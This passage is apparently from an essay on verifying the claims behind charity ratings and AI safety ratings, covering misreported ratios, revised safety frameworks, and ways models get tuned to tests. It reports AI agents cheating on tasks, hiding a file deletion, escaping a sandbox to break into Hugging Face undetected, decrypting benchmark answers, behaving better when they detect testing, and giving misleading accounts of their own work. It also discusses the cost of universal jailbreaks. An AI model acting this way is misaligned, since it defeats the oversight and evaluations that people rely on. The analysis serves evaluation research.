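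Other cases are deliberate. The head of a Rhode Island nonprofit admitted to Scripps Howard that she avoided classifying some costs as fundraising or administration to make her overhead look low. Texas McCombs' *Why Do Nonprofits Misreport Their Financial Performance?* describes an experiment by Eric Chan and Xinyu Zhang in which participants played nonprofit managers and could exaggerate their program expense ratio to attract donations for a real charity. Among those who cared about the charity's mission, 33% of the lower-paid managers exaggerated, compared with 14% of the higher-paid ones. Chan thinks the lower-paid managers felt their sacrifice gave them moral licence. An online game can't show how often real managers exaggerate, but the result is a reason not to assume that well-meaning people report honestly.

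A rater can see that a ratio is wrong without knowing why. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because time sheets help prevent honest mistakes but won't stop someone determined to cheat.

Ling and Neely (2013), in *Charitable ratings and financial reporting quality*, found that highly rated human service charities were more likely than others to understate fundraising costs and overstate their program ratios. Understating costs raises a rating, so charities that do it will tend to be rated highly. The finding therefore doesn't prove that high ratings encourage misreporting, or that charities misreport to reach a particular star cut-off. Either way, donors who choose from the top of the list will see a disproportionate share of false figures.

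### Does outside oversight help?

Oversight seems to reduce the cruder kind of misreporting. Keating and colleagues found that nonprofits subject to an audit requirement were 34 percentage points less likely to leave telemarketers' fees out of their accounts, after allowing for size and other differences. But they found no such effect on moving fees from fundraising to other categories. That may be partly because the second comparison included few nonprofits that weren't subject to an audit. Auditors may also not have been looking for it, since according to Wing and colleagues, the accounting profession did not regard the division of costs between categories as an important audit issue.

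The evidence on state regulation is similarly mixed. Ling and Roberts cite earlier research in which stricter regulation made nonprofits less likely to report zero or understated fundraising costs. In their own data, however, unchanged ratios were more common in strict states. They suggest that regulators question changes in a ratio but did not yet know that an unchanging ratio could also be suspicious. Oversight may therefore remove the errors that regulators look for but leave, or even encourage, others.

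In theory, penalties should help too. Chan and Zhang found that penalising the organisation worked better where pay was low, and penalising the manager where it was high. But a former head of the tax authority's exempt organisations division told Scripps Howard that prosecution for false returns was "rare or nonexistent".

An audit of an AI developer could fail in the same way, whoever appoints the auditor. If a rater gives credit for completing safety tests before release, the auditor has to check the dates of those tests, not just state that the company has good procedures.

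### Do AI developers do what they promise?

The Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify what companies tell it, so it says its AI Safety Index must assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation. News reports and outside research fill some of the gaps, but no equivalent of the telemarketers' reports covers every developer.

Since 2025, a few studies have compared what developers promised with what they did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments to the US government, starting in 2023. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average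 for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A company could score zero without having broken a promise, because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Apple had signed only five months before that cut-off. Some companies largely did not develop models, so the promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. More importantly for a rater, the study could not detect a company falsely claiming to have kept a promise, because it compared companies' promises with their own accounts of their conduct.

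A promise to publish something is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether the document exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of xAI, which committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The study took frameworks at face value when scoring them, and acknowledges that this may overrate companies that write detailed commitments and then ignore them.

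Developers do keep some demanding promises. Many frameworks contain "if-then" commitments, which require a company to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A rater that assumed that developers never follow their frameworks would have been wrong in these cases.

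### Promises that change

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The four companies had the highest grades in the Index, and the Institute advised Anthropic to reverse its change.

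There is a case for such conditions, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several of its panellists share its concerns. But anyone can compare the old and new pledges without sharing those concerns. A rater that looks only at the latest version would find that a developer had kept its word even if the developer had lowered its standard.

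In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers mention meaningful changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected published versions of the frameworks from 12 developers and traced 710 individual commitments across 12 revisions. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn of each meaningful change.

For 64% of the changes, developers' accounts did not state which commitment had changed and in which direction. If a vague mention of the general subject counts as disclosure, 30% still went undisclosed. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Developers failed to identify 70% of the weakened or removed commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

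The exact figures deserve some caution. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. A system built on Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding, and Zhu was the only person to review it. The sample is also small, and developers that frequently revise their frameworks have more influence on the results. But Zhu published the documents and the coding, so the basic finding is easy to check.

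Zhu also found a simple remedy in marked-up versions that show every change to the text, which Anthropic has published for its main framework since version 2.2. In the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, the mark-up showed all five meaningful changes, two of which readers would otherwise have missed on the strict standard. California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework, but not a list of what changed. A developer could therefore publish a persuasive justification that omits the change readers would most want to know about.

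### Four checks for AI raters

A rater can check an organisation's claims against a second source that has its own records and does not depend on the first. A company's blog and its survey answers count as one source because both come from the company. A charity's accounts and tax return may likewise both come from the same accounting firm. If a developer says that an outside group tested a model before release, the rater can ask the group when it had access, which version it tested, and whether it was free to publish what it found. The Institute's latest survey asks developers about their financial and other ties with outside testers, and sending matching questions to the testers would take little extra work.

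A rater should save a dated copy of every policy it grades and compare it with the next version one commitment at a time. Version numbers are not enough, because Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text at the same web address or under the same label. A rater can easily detect such replacements by comparing hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

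Raters can check a company's claims by asking its employees, who know whether a test finished before a release or a week after it. But employees may not answer candidly if they fear for their jobs or own shares in the company. A whistleblowing policy is only partial evidence that they can speak freely. For example, the Index rates the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but says that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

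An AI rater could borrow the list experiment and ask employees how many times in the past year they saw a release go ahead before its planned safety tests were complete. But with only 60 employees, and answers to the harmless questions that typically differ from the average by three, the estimate would be uncertain by at least one release in either direction. That would be precise enough to detect a regular habit but not an occasional lapse. A rater that relies on interviews instead should look for documents that support what employees say, because unhappy employees may be the most willing to talk.

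A rater can check a developer's claims by sampling its records. Suppose a developer claims that every model passes a safety review before staff can use it. The rater asks for a list of all the models staff can use, chooses 30 at random and requests the review for each. If one review in ten is missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one gap is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If none of the 30 reviews is missing, the rater has good evidence that the developer usually does what it claims, but not proof that it always does.

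The rater has to choose the records, because a developer would pick its best. The rater should also check the list of models against other evidence, such as public releases, in case some are missing. Unlike the other three checks, this one requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. If the developer refuses, its claim remains unverified.

### Grading a claim

A rater could use these checks to give every important claim a verification level. The table's example is the claim that an outside team tested a model for two weeks before its release.

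| Level | What the rater has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Good evidence that the claim is false | The team shows that it had access for only three days |
| Stated | Only the developer's word | The developer says so in a survey |
| Documented | Details that someone could check | The developer names the team and gives the dates |
| Corroborated | An independent source that agrees | The team separately gives the same dates |
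| Inspected | Original records that the rater or an auditor selected | The access logs show two weeks of testing |

The procedure has five steps.

1. Rewrite the claim so that evidence could prove it false. "We test our models thoroughly" can't be checked, but a claim that names the model, the test and the date can.
2. Save the source and compare it with earlier versions, so that the developer cannot meet a commitment just by rewriting it.
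3. Look for an independent source, and give the developer a chance to explain any disagreement. As with charities, the cause may be a mistake or a different definition.
4. If the claim is about something the developer does routinely, ask to sample the records.
5. Publish the level and the date beside the mark for the practice itself, and check again when the model or policy changes.

Not every claim needs the highest level of verification. Anyone can check whether a framework contains a particular sentence, but checking how well a company guards its model weights requires access inside the company. The rater should decide in advance which level it expects for each kind of claim, or it will reward developers for whatever is easiest to prove.

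Most raters still wouldn't have time to check every claim from nine developers. They should start with the claims that would change a grade if false, and look hardest at the developers with the best grades, because readers are most likely to rely on those grades.

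## Testing models that may be tuned to the test

Raters that test models themselves don't have to rely on a developer's account of how its model behaves. But the developer can prepare the model for the test, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. A high score may then reflect the preparation more than the model's behaviour with users.

### Three ratings of behaviour

FAR.AI, Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan have each launched a safety rating since July 2026.

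FAR.AI rates a model's safeguards, such as refusal training and filters that screen questions and answers, by what it would cost to defeat them. The researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts on four models, asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other things. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past the safeguards that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker with FAR.AI's tools could spend $58 to find one for Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject, or $24 to find one for cyber attacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

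A price is easier to interpret than a refusal rate because it accounts for attackers who keep trying. But $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group, and the headline figures are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. The Index combines five sets of tests, four of them public. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. For now, the Index includes only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

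Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight than harmless answers. If refusals counted for two thirds of the score, three imaginary models might compare like this.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Overcautious | 98% | 60% | 85 |
| Discriminating | 92% | 95% | 93 |

Ranking models by refusals alone would reverse this order and put a useless model first. The combined score avoids that, but it also ranks a model that complies with 8% of harmful requests above one that complies with 2%. If the requests were about pathogens, a rater might reasonably prefer the overcautious model, so readers need to see both halves of the score.

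Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, also new in December, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

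OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so models from the same developer can differ widely. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large. But the test had only 25 scenarios, so the difference between Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, is too small to mean much.

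Any count of cheating also depends on how much of it the grader detects. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to search for cheating in its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower limits because the search may miss some cases.

### Practising on the questions

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test. This may happen by accident, since public questions get copied onto websites that developers later use as training data. Either way, the model may learn to refuse the requests in the test without learning to refuse similar ones. Four of the five sets of tests in Artificial Analysis's Safety Index are vulnerable to this problem.

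Training on similar questions can raise a model's score even if the training data doesn't include the exact test questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%.

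Some developers had far more practice material than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies and had its own models on the site. They disclose this, and the training experiment doesn't depend on who was treated unfairly. The Arena measures what people like rather than safety, but a safety rater that keeps using the same style of question would give developers similar material to practise on, particularly those whose models it tests most often.

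An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation the test is meant to imitate. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well a model can find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers.

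In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (2026) reports that it carried out more than 17,000 operations and that nobody detected them as they happened. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models whose safeguards withstood FAR.AI's attacks that same month. The results are compatible because FAR.AI tested whether people could misuse the model, not what the model would do to finish a task. A rater should discard the score from a run like this but keep the record of what the model did, which is probably more informative.

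### Submitting the best of many versions

A developer can improve its score without training on the test by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies do this without announcing the policy. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

Some of the benefit of submitting many versions is luck. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points too high on average.

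The gain is larger when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues estimate that choosing the best of ten could add about 100 points, enough for a model to win about 64% of its contests against an equal opponent. Part of that gain may be genuine, because the developer has found a better version. But users benefit only if the developer releases that version, and the Arena did not guarantee that the model on its leaderboard was the one available to the public.

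Safety raters could create the same problem if they let developers see their scores before deciding whether to publish them. Gray Swan avoids this by testing each new release and, it says, publishing every result. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish the score of every version submitted, including private ones, and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Developers might then hold back unfinished models, so a rater would have fewer chances to point out a flaw before release. A rater also can't stop a developer from running public tests on 50 versions internally.

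### Choosing the setup

The same model can get very different scores depending on its instructions, its tools, and the software that connects it to the test. Suppose one model scores 95% in a setup adapted to it but 70% in the standard setup, where a rival scores 80%. The first model is 15 points ahead if its 95% is compared with the rival's 80%, but 10 points behind when both use the standard setup.

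Both of the first model's scores would be correct. A standard setup is better for comparing models, while a setup adapted to the model gives a better idea of what it can do. Adapting the setup matters in a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker would look for the best setup too. A developer that wants to seem safe benefits in such a test from a poor setup that leaves out useful tools or gives the model too little time.

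The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan reports the chance that safeguards against biological misuse will fail in a single attempt, which was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once 44% of the time against Astra and 72% of the time against Neon. The real figures are probably lower, since an attempt similar to one that failed is likely to fail too. But a developer could truthfully advertise the single-attempt figure and lead customers to underestimate the risk.

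Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models on local machines without separate safety filters. Running open models without filters is a reasonable way to estimate what a motivated attacker could do, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. It is less useful to a hospital that plans to run an open model with filters, since its patients would be better protected than the score suggests.

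### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this rate rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rate in Chinese models rose from almost zero to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

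The rate doesn't always rise. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. A rater that reads only a model's written output can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol suspected a test less often or just mentioned its suspicions less often.

Knowing that it is being tested can change how a model behaves. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they heightened that awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

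The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

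If the result holds more widely, a rater could badly underestimate cheating. Suppose a model cheats 34% of the time in ordinary use and 7% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the rater's tests. The rater will record a cheating rate of about 20% and could not tell from that figure that users face a rate of 34%.

On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but the two tied on Gray Swan's. Fable may have recognised more of peralice's tests, or the tasks may have suited it better.

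Tests can make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and a correct explanation had the opposite effect from a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

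A rater therefore can't correct for awareness by lowering every score. A model's interpretation of what the test is about seems to matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. These results don't contradict peralice's, since the added line hinted at the benchmark's purpose by saying that it measured behaviour.

Another experiment suggests why purpose matters so much. TMTPost describes how researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its company's leaders valued honesty but its grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then had each copy promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish the task. A late experimental version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing,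 and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It largely followed the grader rather than the company's leaders. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model, so the figures aren't estimates of how often ordinary models lie, but they show how strongly a guess about the grader could affect a test.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude did when it broke into real systems during Anthropic's security exercises. A model that often suspects it is being tested may therefore be more careful during testing and more reckless in real use.

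### Improvement, tuning or deception

Raters need to separate real improvement from these other causes, just as charity evaluators need to separate real savings from relabelled costs. One approach is to ask the same kind of question in three ways. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each of three imaginary models refuses.

| Cause of the high score | Published test | New questions | New questions in realistic conversations |
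|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Narrow tuning | 95% | 78% | 77% |
| Test recognition | 95% | 94% | 75% |

All three models look equally safe on the published test. The model with narrow tuning does worse on new questions. The model that recognises tests does well on any question that looks like part of a test, but worse on questions that look like ordinary use.

These patterns can have other causes. If every model's score falls by 15 points on the new questions, the questions are probably harder, so the rater should look for models that fall much further than the rest. A harmful request is also harder to spot in a long, realistic conversation. Stewart and colleagues found that refusing such requests is partly a separate tendency from refusing direct ones, so a low score in the last column does not prove that the model recognised the other tests. To check whether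 it did, the rater can keep the task the same and change only the clue that it is a test, as peralice did.

Even then, a model that behaves better in a test isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. False statements about its own work are stronger evidence of intent to deceive. When peralice first read some of the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, they looked like grading errors because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference mattered. A rater that relied on the model's summary would have missed this.

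Some tuning to a test also makes a model safer. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence. If Grok's developer adopted those defences just to climb the leaderboard, an attacker with $58 to spend would have to try something else. Grok would be safer, though less protected against new kinds of attack than against known ones. FAR.AI could later test how far the protection extends by using the attacks it left out of its tests.

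### Defences and what they cost

Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are sensible or favour one company's models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluators, covers both Chatbot Arena and companies like Scale AI because each hides at least part of its process. A rater could reduce the problem by showing a sample of its questions to an independent reviewer and publishing questions once it stops using them.

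Private questions also don't stay private for long. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer receives every question the rater asks. Similarly, Singh and colleagues point out that some companies could collect extra data from the requests sent to their models on the Arena. Raters therefore need to replace their questions regularly, at least for closed models.

But new questions make it harder to compare results over time. If a model's score drops from 95% to 90%, the model may have become less safe or the new questions may be harder. To correct for difficulty, the rater can run the old and new questions on the same unchanged models. If the models average four points lower on the new questions, the rater can add four points to the new scores. This works only if the models weren't tuned to the old questions, because otherwise the correction would hide the tuning.

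Public contests are another source of new questions. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who try to make anonymous models misbehave. In its November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. Developers can't easily prepare for attacks by thousands of people, and hiding the models' names prevents entrants from favouring a company. However, the results depend on who enters and what they try, so figures from different contests may not be comparable.

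FAR.AI avoids favourable setups by running the same attacks under the same conditions on every model. This is fair to developers, but the test conditions may not match what customers buy, because one company may sell its model with strong filters and another may leave filters to the customer. A rater could test each model twice, once in a standard setup and once as an ordinary customer would receive it. Testing twice roughly doubles the cost, and the second result applies only to the version of the product tested.

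Unannounced retests are useful because developers can change a model or its filters after a rating comes out. The rater should buy access under an ordinary account, since a developer that recognises the rater's account could route it to a more careful version. However, an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests may get blocked, and testing is expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours on specialised chips, even with two companies providing free access to their models.

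The price of running a given model has fallen since then, but agents need far longer tests. Every three months, a rater with a small budget could retest a random quarter of the models it rates. Each model would have about a 68% chance of at least one surprise test in a year.

Realistic tests are the best defence against models that recognise tests, but they are hard to build. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that even inconsistent data or an unrealistic response from a tool can reveal a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoided much of the work of making tests realistic by starting from real ChatGPT conversations, taken from users who had allowed their use. They removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply.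 The model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as it did in real use.

They then compared their predictions with what happened after release. For the types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in seven. They were less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, their predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They also underestimated one form of cheating 21-fold, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might reduce.

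Outside raters don't have OpenAI's records, but Williams and colleagues found that public collections of conversations also gave useful, though weaker, predictions. A rater could use the same conversations to test models from every developer. But ordinary conversations contain few attempts to build a weapon. If one in a million replies gave an attacker serious help, a rater would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases and still consider deliberately difficult tests crucial for rare, severe harms.

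## Combining the evidence into one grade

A rater may have accounts, policies, survey answers and test results for the same organisation, and these rarely all support the same grade. To publish one grade, the rater has to decide how much weight to give each and where to set the cutoffs between grades, and those decisions can change the grade even when the evidence stays the same.

### Charity Navigator's old formula

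Charity Navigator's first system added up a charity's scores on seven financial measures, each worth up to ten points, and gave four stars to any charity with at least 60 of the 70 points (Ling and Neely 2012, *Implications of Being a Highly Rated Organization*). A charity that lost ten points on one measure got the same rating as one that lost ten points across several.

When Charity Navigator added a score for accountability and transparency in 2011, it combined the two scores in a less obvious way:

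overall score = 100 − √(((100 − financial score)² + (100 − accountability score)²) / 2)

Charity Navigator used the same formula to combine a charity's two scores until it retired its old star system in 2022. It subtracted each score from 100, squared the two results, averaged the squares, and subtracted the square root of that average from 100. *Navigating the Notches* (Mayo, 2021) lists the minimum scores as 90 for four stars, 80 for three, 70 for two and 55 for one.

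Suppose a charity scores 97 for accountability and 85 for finances. The shortfalls from 100 are 3 and 15, their squares are 9 and 225, and the average of the squares is 117. The square root of 117 is about 10.8, so the charity scores 89.2 and gets three stars. If its financial score rises to 87.5, its overall score becomes 90.9 and it gets four stars.

One step on one measure could produce that rise. From 2016, the financial score consisted of seven measures worth ten points each, plus 30 points that every charity received. Scores on five of the seven moved only in steps of 2.5 points. Most types of charity got full marks for administration if it took less than 15% of their spending, averaged over three years. A charity with a budget of $10 million could gain a star by lowering that average from 15.1% to 14.9%, a cut of $20,000 a year.

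With a plain average, the charity would have scored 91 and had four stars all along. The formula gives a lower result because the two scores differ. It equals 100 − √(m² + d²), where m is the average shortfall from 100 and d is half the gap between the scores. In the example, m is 9 and d is 6. When the scores are equal, d is zero and the formula gives the same result as a plain average.

| Financial score | Accountability score | Plain average | Charity Navigator's formula |
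|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 (four stars) | 90.0 (four stars) |
| 85 | 97 | 91 (four stars) | 89.2 (three stars) |
| 80 | 100 | 90 (four stars) | 85.9 (three stars) |
| 70 | 100 | 85 (three stars) | 78.8 (two stars) |

A charity therefore had good reason to work on its weaker side. Raising accountability from 97 to 100 would have brought the charity in the example to only 89.4, still three stars. This incentive makes sense if donors need a charity to be both well governed and financially sound. But if a charity's weaker side was its finances, the incentive put more pressure on its spending ratios.

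Charity Navigator has since returned to a weighted average and moved some of its cut-offs. It now gives three stars for scores from 75 to 89, so a score of 76, which used to earn two stars, earns three.

The weight of each area now depends on how many areas Charity Navigator has scored. *Boost Your Charity Navigator Rating*, a set of 2023 webinar slides from the accounting firm Armanino, gives two examples. One charity earned four stars with 93% across two areas, and another earned three stars with 87% across all four. The second may be the worse charity, or it may have scored lower only because Charity Navigator assessed it in more areas.

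### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute leaves most of the weighing to experts. For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven reviewers read the evidence on its 37 indicators. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain close to their own expertise, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six results. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with plus and minus grades in between.

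The domains all have the same weight but contain between four and ten indicators, so an indicator can count for more in a small domain than in a large one. Three of the four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the overall grade. That is almost seven times as much as a company's record on major safety incidents, which is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. The reviewers may well have chosen more sensible weights, but readers can't check which weights they used.

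### A C or a C+

OpenAI scored 2.28 and received a C. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the Institute appears to round down, since all 17 overall scores in its last two editions fit that rule. Mistakes are easy to make with a score this close to a cut-off, and the Institute's results table gives OpenAI a C while the text above it gives a C+.

In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+. OpenAI's score then fell by 0.03 to 2.28, which lowered its grade to a C. Google DeepMind kept its C even though its score fell by 0.07, from 2.08 to 2.01.

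OpenAI's lower overall grade doesn't show that the company had become less safe. Two of the eight reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and the Institute had added indicators on major incidents and military use. OpenAI's grade went up in two domains, down in three and stayed the same in one. A single reviewer could also have changed the overall grade. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them gave OpenAI a B- instead of a C, its overall score would rise by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

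The rounding rule affects more than OpenAI. If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would move up.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
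| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Under the other rounding rule, the top grade would be a B- instead of a C+, and one company would fail instead of three. Rounding down is defensible in a safety rating, where giving a dangerous company too high a grade is probably worse than giving a careful one too low a grade. But readers should know how much rounding down lowers the grades.

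Rounding also hides differences within domains, because an F covers everything from zero to just under 0.7. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same letter grades in five domains, and in the sixth, governance, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai's overall score is nevertheless 0.01 higher. The Institute could show these differences by publishing the domain scores as numbers.

### Do the weights change the order?

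Readers can use the domain letters to try other weights. OpenAI's letters are C+, C, C+, D+, C and B-, worth 2.3, 2.0, 2.3, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7. They average 2.10, which is lower than the official 2.28, presumably because the Institute rounded the letters down.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Average of all six domain letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
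| All six letters, combined with Charity Navigator's old formula | 2.44 | 2.06 | 1.89 |
| Average of Risk Assessment and Current Harms only | 2.50 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The third row uses shortfalls from an A+, which is worth 4.3. Anthropic loses the most with this formula because its grades are the most uneven, ranging from a B+ for information sharing to a D+ for existential safety.

In the last row, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie for second place. A hospital choosing a model might reasonably look only at these two domains, which cover how companies test their models, how the models perform on safety benchmarks, and what harm they have caused. OpenAI's lead in the letter grades comes entirely from the other domains, where it scores higher on its safety framework, its governance and its preparations for more capable AI. A regulator may care about those as much as about today's models.

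The weights matter less for the top of the table than this tie suggests. OpenAI's letter is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in every domain, and Anthropic's is at least as good as OpenAI's, so no choice of weights can reverse the order of the three if the letters are used. With the unrounded scores, the order could change if Risk Assessment had enough weight, because the Institute says that OpenAI leads in that domain, where all three have a C+.

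Further down the ranking, the order does depend on the weights. Meta ranks fourth overall but has a D- for Current Harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank lower overall but each have a C- in that category. Someone who cared mainly about current harms would put both companies ahead of Meta.

### Fixed rules and expert judgment

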